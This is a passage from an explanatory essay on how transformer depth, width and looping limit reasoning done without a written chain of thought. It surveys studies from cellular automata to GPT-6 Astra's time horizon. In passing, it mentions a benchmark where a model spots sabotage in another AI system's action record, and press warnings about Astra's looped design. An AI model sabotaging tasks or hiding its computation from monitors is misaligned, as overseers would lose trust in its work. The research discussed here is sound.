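Mixture-of-experts models separate parameters from steps even further. Each layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues specified a model with 28 layers, a width of 2,048 and 64 experts per layer, of which 8 run on each token. It has 91 billion parameters and uses about 11 billion of them for each token. By the formula, an ordinary ("dense") model of the same depth and width would have only 1.4 billion. The experts in a layer run in parallel, so they add a lot of storage but hardly any depth.

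An automatic version of the calculation gave this model a depth of 4,096, against 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The program overestimates depth; the Gemma figure calculated by hand is 8,754. The researchers conclude that mixture-of-experts models likely have lower depth than dense ones. That is plausible, but the comparison is loose. The test model has 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48, which by itself accounts for about two thirds of the difference. The researchers also measured the test model on 512 tokens and Gemma on its maximum of about 128,000. Still, the example shows that a model's total parameter count can be a very poor guide to how many steps it takes.

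### What models do with their added layers

A model with twice as many layers could use them to carry a chain of reasoning twice as far, or to do the same work in smaller steps. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) investigated which happens in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mainly by examining Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on school mathematics problems.

In one experiment, Csordás and colleagues ran a problem through the model, ran it again with one layer skipped, and measured how much the work of the later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed it a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed it much less and had almost no effect on what the model computed at later tokens. The late layers still mattered for the token the model was about to produce, but they seem to adjust its scores largely independently, without using one another's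 partial results. When the researchers converted the lists from partway through the model into token scores, the leading candidates began to match the final ones near the middle, at about the point where skipping a layer began to matter less.

If models chained their steps through the layers, harder questions should use the later layers more. For example, "In which country was the author of this book born?" takes two lookups, and the second depends on the result of the first. Csordás and colleagues tested models on questions that needed different numbers of lookups and on competition mathematics problems of about five difficulty levels. They found no shift towards later layers as the number of lookups or the difficulty increased.

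Their most direct test compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they fitted a linear formula to predict the larger model's lists from the smaller model's. Layers at the same relative position, such as the middle of each model, matched best, as if the larger model were a stretched version of the smaller one. If the larger model's extra layers did something entirely new, the smaller model's lists should have predicted those layers' lists poorly.

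This is evidence against the idea that a larger model iterates further, but it isn't conclusive. The matching shows that the two models do broadly similar things in the same order. A short computation that only the larger model can do might change the lists too little to disturb that pattern. The samples were also small, with 10 problems in most experiments and 20 for each level of difficulty. Depth also clearly correlates with ability. Among 132 open models, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper ones scored better on standard tests, even after allowing for other differences in scale. They also cite work in which removing half of a model's layers caused little loss on a test of general knowledge but a larger one on mathematics, where one would expect steps to matter most.

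The pattern may come from training. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics alone, the models did use more of their layers for later steps in a computation. Further training a Llama model on the same material didn't have that effect for most examples. Csordás and colleagues suggest that a model trained on ordinary text uses much of its depth to refine predictions of words that nobody could predict exactly, and that it might use its layers differently if it didn't have to make such predictions.

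Hu, Zhou and Zhang applied similar methods to the Qwen-2.5 family. They defined effective depth as the number of layers before the model stops overwriting earlier information and begins to reinforce it. On school mathematics, the effective depth of the instruction-tuned versions was 21 of 28 layers at 1.5 billion parameters, 21 of 28 at 7 billion, 33 of 48 at 14 billion and 47 of 64 at 32 billion. Models with more layers therefore use more of them, roughly in proportion, but the largest of these models has about 21 times the parameters of the smallest and only a little over twice the effective depth.

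Versions trained to write long chains of thought reason better but showed no greater effective depth. Models also used no more effective depth on competition problems than on simple language questions. Hu and colleagues conclude that the gains from such training come from the written text, not from deeper computation on each token.

They acknowledge that their measure isn't very steady. An alternative based on the token scores puts the turning point much later in most of the models, often after 90% of the layers, but at the second layer for one of the smallest models on school mathematics. The exact fractions are therefore unreliable. Both studies found, though, that a model doesn't take more steps within a pass when a question needs them.

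### Can width replace a step?

Since depth grows so slowly, much of what a larger model gains must come from its width. A wider layer can store more facts and more shortcuts, which can save steps. The theorems imply that width cannot replace steps indefinitely for problems like the five cups unless it grows faster than any polynomial, but they don't establish how well it can replace a few steps.

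Rodkin, Orel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested this on cellular automata. Each problem used a row of 20 black or white cells and a hidden rule that sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of the two neighbours on each side. These five cells can form 32 patterns, and a rule assigns a colour to each, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules. A network received ten successive rows and had to predict the row one, two, three or four steps later. The researchers trained a separate network for each distance on 950,000 examples and tested it on rules absent from its training data.

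Because each problem has a new rule, the network can't use the easiest shortcut, which is to store a table in advance that gives the result of several steps at once. Two steps of a five-cell rule are equivalent to one step of a nine-cell rule, so the table for a single rule would need 2⁹ = 512 entries to jump two steps, and 2¹⁷ = 131,072 to jump four. The network also can't build the two-step table from the examples, because ten rows show what happens to a cell two steps later only 160 times, too few to fill in 512 entries. To predict two steps ahead, it therefore has to work out the one-step rule and apply it twice.

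A transformer with four layers and a width of 128 predicted the next row without error 95% of the time. Its accuracy was 40% for two steps and below 25% for three and four. When Rodkin and colleagues gave the network the rule, it was still nearly perfect at one step and no better than before at two or more, so working out the rule wasn't the main difficulty.

Then they varied the shape of the network. Adding layers improved accuracy at two steps until the network had about six layers, and at three steps until it had about twelve. Widening the layers made little difference at any distance. The largest gain came between widths of 64 and 128. Going from 128 to about 500 added very little, even though it multiplies the parameters in each layer by about 16. Merrill and Sabharwal's trained models also gained more from depth than from width on the five-object problem, although a lookup table for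 short sequences was at least possible there.

Still, prediction four steps ahead remained poor even with 16 layers. Rodkin and colleagues also let the network repeat its layers a variable number of times, which helped a transformer at two steps but not at three or four. Yet the same four-layer network scored above 90% at every distance from one to four steps ahead once they trained it to write out the rows in between. It could evidently apply the rule, so part of the problem was that training on final answers alone does little to help a network discover the intermediate steps. The researchers caution that their findings on small networks may not carry over to large language models.

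They also gave a version of the task to language models that could reason in text, as a story about friends around a table who raise their hands according to a hidden rule. With seven friends and a simpler rule, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, got about 72% right for the next round and almost as many, 69%, for four rounds ahead. With 20 friends and the five-cell rule, no model they tested reached 10%, even for the next round.

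An older experiment on a different automaton has had more influence on forecasters. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell in a grid is alive or dead. At the next step, a cell with exactly two live neighbours stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is alive, and any other cell is dead. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, built small networks to predict the grid n steps ahead. Their smallest design has 2n + 1 layers and 23n + 2 parameters, or 25 parameters for one step and 71 for three. They knew it could do the task because they had set the parameters by hand and got perfect predictions.

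Training rarely found those parameters. Springer and Kenyon trained 64 networks of each size from random starting values, on a million grids each, and counted a network as a success only if it made no errors. At the smallest size, 3 of the 64 learned to predict one step, and none learned two. For more than half to succeed, the layers had to be three times as wide as necessary when predicting one step, and four times when predicting two. For three, four or five steps, even 24 times the necessary width, the widest they tried, was not enough. Because each unit in a layer connects to every unit in the one before, 24 times the width means several hundred times the parameters.

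*How I'm thinking about GPT-N* uses this result to argue that networks will seldom discover exact rules, even when they have the capacity for them. This argument has some force, because if the surplus needed to learn a procedure rises this quickly with its length, a network's ability to represent a long procedure gives little reason to expect that it will learn it.

But the experiment doesn't test whether width can replace steps, because the networks already had enough layers for every step they had to predict. Springer and Kenyon think the extra width helped because a network learns a rule only if some small part of it happens to start with suitable values (the lottery ticket hypothesis), and a wider network has more parts that might. In line with this, changing the sign of a single starting value in a successful minimal network made training fail about 20% of the time. Size also helps in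 Gwern's similar picture of a large network as many competing sub-models.

The rise with the number of steps is also not entirely regular. The widest networks did better at four steps than at three, and Springer and Kenyon couldn't explain why. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) later reported the same failure to learn three or more steps in the minimal design. But according to *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026), learning becomes much easier with a different activation function, the simple operation that each unit applies to its sum. If so, part of the difficulty came from the activation function used in the earlier networks.

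### Multiplication

For some years, long multiplication was the standard example of a task that language models should have been able to do but couldn't. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested the models of the time on multiplying two three-digit numbers. ChatGPT got 55% right and GPT-4 got 59%, and accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew longer.

They then listed every multiplication problem up to three digits by three or two digits by four, about 1.8 million in all, and trained GPT-3 on most of them, keeping a fifth for validation and testing. The model was almost perfect on held-out problems of the sizes it was trained on, so it had done more than memorize answers. On larger problems its accuracy dropped sharply. Training for far longer, at a cost of about $50,000, didn't help.

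Two facts count against a shortage of steps as the explanation. Threshold circuits can multiply long numbers at constant depth, so the number of layers alone doesn't rule the task out. When Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 to write out the whole calculation before answering, which gave it many more steps, it again did almost perfectly on the practised sizes and failed on larger ones.

Their explanation is that the model matches pieces of a problem with pieces from its training data. Some of these patterns are easy to learn. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and its first digit depends largely on their first digits. A model that has learned these patterns can get the first and last digits of an answer right without carrying out the whole multiplication.

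A model can solve small problems using patterns and stored results instead of a procedure. There are 810,000 ways to multiply two three-digit numbers, which is small next to GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. There are 81 million for four-digit numbers and 8.1 billion for five-digit numbers. Each digit added to both numbers makes the table a hundred times larger, while the written method is only somewhat longer for five digits than for three. A larger model that relied on storage could therefore handle only another digit or two. To get further, it would have to learn the procedure. The failures of 2023 show that one model didn't learn it from this training, but they don't rule out that a larger model, or one with more varied training, could.

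### The same steps with fewer parameters

In an ordinary model, each extra layer adds both a step and more parameters, so it is hard to tell which of the two helps. A looped model separates them by running the same layers several times before producing a token. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compares three models: one with k layers, one that runs k layers L times, and an ordinary one with k × L separate layers. The looped model has as many parameters as the first and takes as many steps as the third.

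They trained small models to answer three kinds of problem immediately. The first was adding as many as 32 three-digit numbers. The second used a string of 256 letters, made up of only four different letters. The model had to find the previous occurrence of the last letter, read the letter after it, and repeat the search from there, up to 32 times. Guessing scores at least 25% because there are only four possible answers. The third was school arithmetic problems written in symbols, in which each quantity depends on others.

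| Problem | Layers | Run once | Looped | Deep model with separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers | 1 | 0.0% | 99.6% (12 times) | 100% (12 layers) |
| Adding 32 numbers | 2 | 38.8% | 99.5% (6 times) | 100% (12 layers) |
| Following letters, 32 hops | 1 | 49.0% | 99.5% (6 times) | 99.6% (6 layers) |
| School arithmetic | 1 | 24.5% | 73.2% (8 times) | 73.2% (8 layers) |

On these problems, the deep model's extra parameters contributed almost nothing. A single layer run twelve times added 32 numbers about as well as twelve different layers with twelve times the parameters. The shallow models also did worse as the problems grew. In Saunshi and colleagues' fuller addition results, an ordinary two-layer model got 85.8% right with 8 numbers, 71.5% with 16, and 38.8% with 32, while the looped version stayed above 99%.

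Saunshi and colleagues didn't test a single, much wider layer with as many parameters as the deep model, so their results alone don't show whether width would have done as well. Rodkin and colleagues' results with widened networks suggest that it often wouldn't have. The problems also suit looping unusually well, since each consists of repeating much the same step. Separate layers would have more of an advantage on a task whose steps all differ.

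Ordinary text demands both knowledge and reasoning, and there the parameters did matter. Saunshi and colleagues trained three language models on 250 billion tokens of text each: a 24-layer model with a billion parameters, a 4-layer model that ran its layers once, and a 4-layer model that ran them six times in a loop. On questions that test memorised facts, the 4-layer model scored 1.8% without looping and 6.7% with it, against 11.2% for the 24-layer model, so looping closed about half of the gap. On mathematical word problems, looping closed about three quarters of the gap, raising the 4-layer model's score from 9.7% to 24.8%, against 29.3% for the 24-layer model. On simple exercises meant to test reasoning with as little knowledge as possible, the looped model scored 56.9% and the 24-layer model 47.5%, even though the looped model had only a sixth as many layers in which to store knowledge.

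The looped model remained worse at predicting text, which is what developers usually measure when they decide how large to make a model. Someone who compared the two designs only on that measure would choose the one with more parameters and might not notice that the other reasons about as well. Looping also helped with memorised facts, where extra steps would seem to matter little, perhaps because a model needs several steps to find and use a fact it has stored. At this scale, more steps made up for a good part of the missing parameters, and for most of them on reasoning tasks.

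## What models can do when they must answer at once

Rodkin, Saunshi and their colleagues trained small networks on one kind of problem at a time. The largest commercial models are trained on an enormous amount of text, so they may have learned shortcuts that no small network could store. If size can make up for missing steps, the effect should appear when one of these models has to answer a hard question at once. Such tests provide the best evidence that size can compensate. They show that the models' ability to answer at once is large and growing, though it is hard to tell how much of the growth comes from size.

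### Measuring an answer in human minutes

Recent models write a chain of thought by default, so testers have to prevent it. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff extended earlier tests by Ryan Greenblatt, one of their co-authors. They wrote separate instructions for each benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) and restricted the output format so that a model could return only its answer. Programming tasks are harder to control because a model can reason in code comments, so for one such benchmark they forbade comments and any planning inside print statements. Their main results leave out the longer tasks and use only questions with short answers.

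They borrowed a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, to put very different questions on one scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. METR applies it to software tasks and lets the models reason in writing.

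A model's success rate p usually falls as the human time t rises, so the researchers fit an S-shaped curve to it:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s).

Here h is the horizon and s sets how steeply success falls. At t = h, the predicted success rate is one half. If h is 3 minutes and s is 0.5, the model should solve two thirds of the questions that take a person 45 seconds, a third of those that take 12 minutes, and a fifth of those that take 48 minutes. A model with a 3-minute horizon can therefore solve a fair number of much longer questions and still fail plenty of shorter ones.

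The human time is the average for someone with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. Ward and colleagues had time measurements for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they showed Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, examples of measured times and asked it for estimates. The person has an external aid and the model has none, so the comparison, if anything, disadvantages the model. The researchers also point out that a model trained to reason in writing is not usually asked for an answer alone, which may lower its score.

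On the other hand, the time a person takes on a task is a poor measure of how many sequential steps it requires. A person may spend most of an hour reading, while a transformer processes all the tokens of a text in parallel. A person may also work out something that the model has stored. So a horizon of three minutes does not mean that the model does three minutes of sequential thought in one pass.

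### The trend up to GPT-5.5

Ward and colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and several other fields. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes. Since 2019, the horizon has doubled every 373 days, about half as fast as METR's horizons for models that reason in writing.

To see how much these figures depended on the choice of questions, the researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times with benchmarks, questions and model answers drawn at random from those they had. In 95% of the repeats, the doubling time fell between 167 and 691 days. The value for a single model is even less certain. For GPT-5.5, the range is 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

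The trend is fairly stable. Leaving out any one model hardly changes it, and neither does adding the longer tasks. Within single fields, the doubling time ranges from 246 to 387 days. When the researchers used only questions with measured human times, the doubling time was 349 days, so Claude's estimates don't seem to have created the trend. But the range around that figure is wider, from 166 to 1,883 days.

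Their second measure of difficulty uses reasoning tokens instead of human times. They gave each question eight times to o3-mini, a small OpenAI model that reasons in writing, and counted the fewest reasoning tokens it needed for a correct answer. They dropped questions that o3-mini never solved, though models answering at once rarely solved those either. On this scale, GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time on questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens, and this token threshold has doubled every 437 days.

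To produce those 1,500 tokens, o3-mini needs 1,500 forward passes, while GPT-5.5 gets the same answer in one pass or very few. This supports the view that a bigger model can do without written steps, but it gives no reason to think that GPT-5.5 performs 1,500 steps in sequence, which its number of layers would hardly allow. Many of o3-mini's tokens may go to checking its work, recovering from a false start, or deriving something that GPT-5.5 already knows.

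The models could be remembering answers instead of reasoning. Ward and colleagues concede that some of the benchmarks test factual recall, but they say many others depend heavily on reasoning, so the headline figure tracks reasoning "well, but imperfectly". A commenter on their post on the forum LessWrong objected that redrawing the benchmarks at random cannot settle whether the models are remembering answers. If a third of the benchmarks tested knowledge of baseball players' birthdays, and models learned the birthdays, the horizon would rise and the calculated uncertainty would be small.

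The objection is sound, but it matters less to the dispute over size than it may seem. Storing knowledge is one of the main ways parameters could replace computational steps, so a model that recalls an intermediate result instead of computing it is doing what supporters of scaling predict. Their case would be weakened more if the models had stored whole answers, because those don't help with new problems.

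Another commenter noticed that success did not fall steadily as the time a person would need increased. Claude Opus 4.7 did well on questions that take under a minute or about an hour, but badly on those that take five minutes. In the main analysis, nearly all the tasks above half an hour are of one kind, spotting sabotage in a record of another AI system's actions. A person probably needs an hour for such a record mostly because it is long. The researchers replied that their full collection contains many more long tasks, and that leaving out any one benchmark does not change their conclusions. This supports their estimate of the doubling time, but the long end of the curve is still based on very little evidence.

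### GPT-6 Astra

Ward and colleagues extrapolated their trend to about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has probably already passed the 2028 figure.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found that Astra has no setting that turns off its reasoning. The follow-up study *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* therefore used the low reasoning setting and prompted the model to recall its answers. OpenAI's count of hidden reasoning tokens was zero for every answer in a set of about 71,000.

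The study used 37 of the earlier benchmarks, and Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them. This makes the fit unreliable, because a curve can't show where success falls to 50% if the model completes nearly every task in some benchmarks, regardless of length. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fitted horizon was 2.5 hours. Resampling the data gave a lower limit of 13 minutes for the horizon and no meaningful upper limit.

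The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered their estimate of the horizon to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. Their overall guess is 15 to 40 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* compares this with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes, which was based only on mathematics.

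A commenter objected that nobody knows whether Astra would score zero on two-hour tasks, and preferred to say only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes. The study's own checks support the objection, because the estimate changes by a factor of four depending on how many imaginary benchmarks are added. When the imaginary tasks start at two hours, the middle estimate is 1.1 hours with one such benchmark, 39 minutes with three, and 16 minutes with twenty.

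The scores on individual benchmarks need no such assumption:

| Task, answered at once | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chained lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (inferring a rule from coloured grids) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Hashes (codes that a program computes from data) | 4% | 20% |
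| KenKen (number grids with sums and products) | 3% | 15% |

Several of the largest gains are on tasks where one step depends on another. In the chained lookups, each lookup determines the next, and Astra made no errors with chains of up to ten. So a single pass can perform at least ten simple dependent steps. Byrnes worried in 2020 that a model might have too few layers left after recovering an idea to do much with it. For short chains, that worry now looks exaggerated.

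Ten is still a fixed number, though, and models do much worse on other puzzles. To fill a square in a sudoku or a KenKen, a solver often has to fill several others first, or try a number and see whether it leads to a contradiction. Astra's horizon is about 15 seconds for KenKen alone and about 24 minutes for competition mathematics. These are so far apart that a single horizon for the whole model is not very informative, and neither result predicts the other.

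### Chained recall

Some questions take several lookups from memory, which researchers call hops. "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" takes two hops, one from the song to John Lennon and one from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Asking for the city where that spouse was born would add a third. Models often fail at the combined question even when they can answer a separate question about each fact.

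Part of the difficulty is the order of the layers. Earlier research suggests that a model stores a fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. Suppose it identifies the song's performer at layer 20, but the layers that store Lennon's marriage are around layer 10. It has then already passed the layers where it could use the name. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, observe that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, so if order were the only problem, a model should get about half of the questions right.

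They tested this with 693 invented pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing", which no model could have seen before. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the separate facts. For 450 of the pairs, they also trained the models on a question that required both facts, along with its answer, to teach them to put two facts together. Then they asked the models the same kind of question about the other 243 pairs.

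The models recalled the individual facts perfectly and could combine them when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they answered at once. Balesni and colleagues then trained the first facts into Llama's lower layers and the second facts into higher layers, so that the facts were in the right order. Accuracy stayed around chance, both in this test and when they trained the model to represent the linking name (here "Hay") partway through the pass.

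Yet these models can combine two facts. They succeeded when both facts appeared together in a training document or in the prompt, and when only one of the facts was invented. For example, after training on the statement that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite programming language. The number of layers was the same in every case, so the failures must have come from how the models had learned the facts.

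Balesni and colleagues mention that a model may store some facts more than once. If ordinary training leaves copies of a well-known fact at several depths, the model can find one after working out the linking name. A larger model has room for more copies, so extra parameters could replace a second pass in this way. Balesni and colleagues' experiments don't test this explanation, and they say it remains unclear how two-hop ability changes with model size.

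*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to answering whether size helps. The researchers used real facts and tried to remove every question that a model could guess. For instance, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born may answer "the United States" just because she is American. They found that 85% of the questions in an earlier collection allowed this kind of shortcut. They kept only questions whose starting point and answer did not appear together in any of 4.8 billion documents, which left 7,232 questions.

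They then tested 41 models from nine families, and counted only questions for which the model knew both facts separately. The best models combined the facts in over 80% of these questions when the link was a country, but in only about 6% when it was a year. Only 166 questions in the collection link through a country, compared with 6,975 that link through a year.

Larger models scored only marginally higher than smaller ones when they answered at once, but scores rose clearly with size when the models used a chain of thought. Of the studies of recall, this one comes closest to testing the effect of size, and its result counts against the view that larger models can make up for a lack of iterative computation. But the models are from 2024 or earlier, and more recent ones do much better on questions with even more links.

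In September 2026, Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…*, reported an informal test of Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One question asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one who gave his name to the airport of a certain city. Subramani made the question longer by describing the city in more and more roundabout ways:

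| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

He wrote 24 questions and asked both models each one at least 20 times. From the results he estimates that, when some of the facts are fairly rare, Astra can manage four or five hops and Sol two or three. He had invented many of the questions himself, so he no longer thought it likely that Astra had seen the answers in training. The drop from 70% to 62% could easily be chance, but the overall decline is steep, and the last description adds only one well-known fact.

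Subramani thinks a person who knew the facts would need less than two minutes to answer the questions Astra gets wrong. That is far below the 15 to 40 minutes in the follow-up study, so a model's horizon on a broad collection of tasks can badly overstate what it can do with a chain of facts. He also showed both models a short coded message with its solution and asked them to decode another, and neither succeeded in any of 20 attempts.

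Models can fail at even very short tasks of this type. A commenter under Ward and colleagues' post reported that GPT-5.5, without a chain of thought, could not reliably count down while replacing the multiples of 7 with another word, even with numbers below 100. There are only 14 such multiples, and a model of any size could store them in a table, so the failure must have a cause other than too few parameters or layers. Perhaps counting rarely requires this information, and the model never learned to retrieve it while counting.

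### More positions, the same layers

Testers can add filler tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 500, to a prompt to give the model more computation without letting it reason in writing. The model can use what it computes at these extra positions to produce its answer.

Filler tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 500, add no sequential steps to a model's computation. They are the same whatever the model has worked out, so unlike the tokens in a chain of thought, they can't carry a result back to the first layer. They help only with work that can be split into parts and done in parallel, such as counting ballots.

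In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, filler tokens substantially improved Astra's results on competition mathematics. Astra solved 77.1% of the problems with no filler. Ten filler tokens added 2 percentage points, 50 added 6.5, 100 added 9.5, and 500 added 12.4, while 1,000 brought no further gain. The researchers call these quick experiments, but the gains on mathematics are much larger than chance would explain.

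Competition problems often have several cases to check or quantities to work out independently, and a model could do these in parallel at the filler positions. Whether Astra does this is unknown, but it solved the additional problems without any extra layers, so it already had enough depth for them. With 500 filler tokens, it closed about half the gap to a perfect score. Much of what Astra gets wrong in competition mathematics is therefore due to a limit on how much parallel work it can do in one pass. This favours the scaling side, because wider layers also add parallel work.

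Scores on other tasks rose less. The score on hashes rose about 4.5 points from 20.4%, and the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose about 3 points from 89.4%. On one benchmark with numerical answers, ten filler tokens lowered the score by 14 points, so filler can also distract a model.

### How much of this is size?

The yearly doubling reflects everything developers changed between GPT-2 and GPT-5.5, not just size. They added parameters, but they also used more and better data, changed their training methods and altered the architecture. Because they also stopped publishing the sizes of their largest models, nobody outside the companies can work out how much of the doubling came from size. For example, the account of data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives neither a parameter count nor a number of layers.

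Ward and colleagues also analysed 35 open models, whose sizes are known. One of the co-authors reports in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* that a model needs only about 1.3 times as many layers to double its horizon. He adds that the comparison had several confounding factors and that the group isn't very confident in the number.

Width is the obvious confounder. If developers keep proportions the same, a model with 1.3 times the layers has about 2.2 times the parameters (1.3³), so the result may reflect overall size rather than depth alone. That would favor the scaling side, because the horizon would grow nearly in proportion to the number of parameters. Yang and colleagues found much smaller gains from size, but they measured one narrow ability, whereas a horizon also rises when a larger model knows more. To separate depth from width, researchers would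 have to train models of different shapes on the same data and measure their horizons, as Merrill and Sabharwal did for the five-object problem.

The co-author's figure of 1.3 times the layers per doubling can be roughly checked against Astra. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4 came out about three years before GPT-5.5, so at the average rate the horizon doubled about three times between them. The increase from GPT-5.5's 3 minutes to Astra's estimated 19 adds another 2.6 doublings. At the co-author's figure, Astra would need more than four times GPT-4's depth, but according to Pachocki it has at most twice. If both figures are roughly right, added depth explains less than half of the doublings. The rest would have to come from wider layers, stored knowledge, or training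 that teaches a model to make better use of its layers. Csordás and colleagues saw a small example of such training in transformers trained only on mathematics, which used more of their layers.

Astra may also differ from earlier models in design. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that part of the network is looped, like the models Saunshi and colleagues trained. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the technique. Subramani suspects that looping accounts for much of the jump in chained recall, even if the total depth has hardly changed. A model that returns to its early layers gets another chance to look up a fact stored there, and it brings back a full list of numbers instead of a single token. This would solve the problem of facts stored in the wrong order without extra copies of those facts. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about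 how language models are built, is less sure that looping is special. He argues that repeated layers add hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, that a larger model would have the same effect, and that the press may have misunderstood what OpenAI did.

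## What repeated passes add

A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers runs through its layers again for each token, so in theory its fixed number of layers no longer limits how many steps it can compute in sequence. But longer reasoning also gives the model more chances to make a mistake, and larger models make fewer mistakes.

### How writing turns layers into a loop

In the five-cup example, the ball starts at place 1 and the swaps are 1–3, 3–5, 2–4 and 2–5. Suppose the model writes down where the ball is after each swap. In the first pass, attention retrieves the starting place and the first swap, a feed-forward step computes the ball's new place, and the model writes "3". In the next pass, attention retrieves that "3" and the second swap, and the model writes "5". The third swap doesn't involve place 5, so the model writes "5" again, and after the fourth it writes "2".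 The model is now iterating, and because each pass applies just one swap, the same few layers are enough for a list of any length.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that this works for any circuit, not only for cups. They number the circuit's gates so that each gate comes after the ones it depends on, and the transformer writes one token per gate, a 0 or a 1. Before each token, attention fetches the bits that the next gate needs from the question or the text so far, and the feed-forward step combines them. For the circuit "(not A) and B", with A = 0 and B = 1, the model writes 1 for "not A" and then 1 for the whole formula. Each written bit is available at the first layer of the next pass, however many levels of gates it took to compute, so a deeper circuit doesn't require a transformer with more layers.

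By the theorem, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that circuits with T gates can solve, if it writes about T tokens. Its width has to grow only with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to distinguish the positions. With a polynomial number of tokens, such a transformer can solve every problem in P, including those that a model of logarithmic depth probably cannot solve.

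The proof stores the plan of the circuit in the numbers that mark each position, so it uses a different transformer for each input length. It shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them. It is still relevant to Byrnes's worry that a model would spend most of its layers recovering an idea from its own notes, because each token in the proof carries only one bit. Passing so little information between passes can make the chain much longer, but it doesn't make the problem unsolvable.

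A very short chain adds much less. Li and colleagues also proved that writing about log n tokens before answering still leaves a transformer in TC0, provided it stores its numbers with about log n bits in a simple fixed-point format. Suppose a model writes ten tokens, each a 0 or a 1. There are only 1,024 possible texts, so a circuit can try them all at once. For each text, the circuit checks whether every token is the one the model would have written after the tokens before it. Exactly one text passes, and the circuit reads the answer from that one. This takes constant depth, and because a chain of log₂ n such tokens has only n possible texts, the circuit's size stays polynomial. For a chain of 1,000 tokens, the circuit would have to try 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts.

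Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that for problems like the five cups, the number of written steps has to grow faster than log n. For 1,024 swaps, the obvious written method takes 1,024 tokens, and the model runs all its layers for each one. Their construction needs a single pass through 45 layers. Adding layers takes less computation than writing out steps when a problem has a shortcut like combining swaps in pairs.

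### Squaring with written steps

No one knows of such a shortcut for repeated squaring. With N = 77 and a starting number of 2, the model writes 4, 16, 25, 9 and so on. Each new number takes one multiplication and one division with remainder, which threshold circuits can do at constant depth, so a fixed number of layers is enough for each step. If N has 600 digits and a token holds three digits, writing the results of 1,024 squarings takes about 200,000 tokens. That is long but feasible, whereas the width needed to do all the squarings in one pass with the multiplication trick is not. Writing out the results doesn't make the squarings any faster than doing them in turn.

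Li and colleagues trained small transformers on a version that replaces N with prime numbers below 1,000, so that each result fits in one token. They compared three ways of training. Some models saw only the question and the final answer. Others also had to predict the intermediate results at earlier positions, but could not read those results back. The rest wrote the intermediate results and read them before going on.

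The second group matters because written steps give a model more information during training as well as more steps. The third group, whose models read their results back, did better than the second on squaring, on following five objects, and on working out the output of a circuit, so the information was not the whole benefit. The advantage was largest for models with few layers. On squaring, models that read their results back needed only one layer. On the five objects, models that couldn't do so mostly stayed at about 20%, the rate for guessing.

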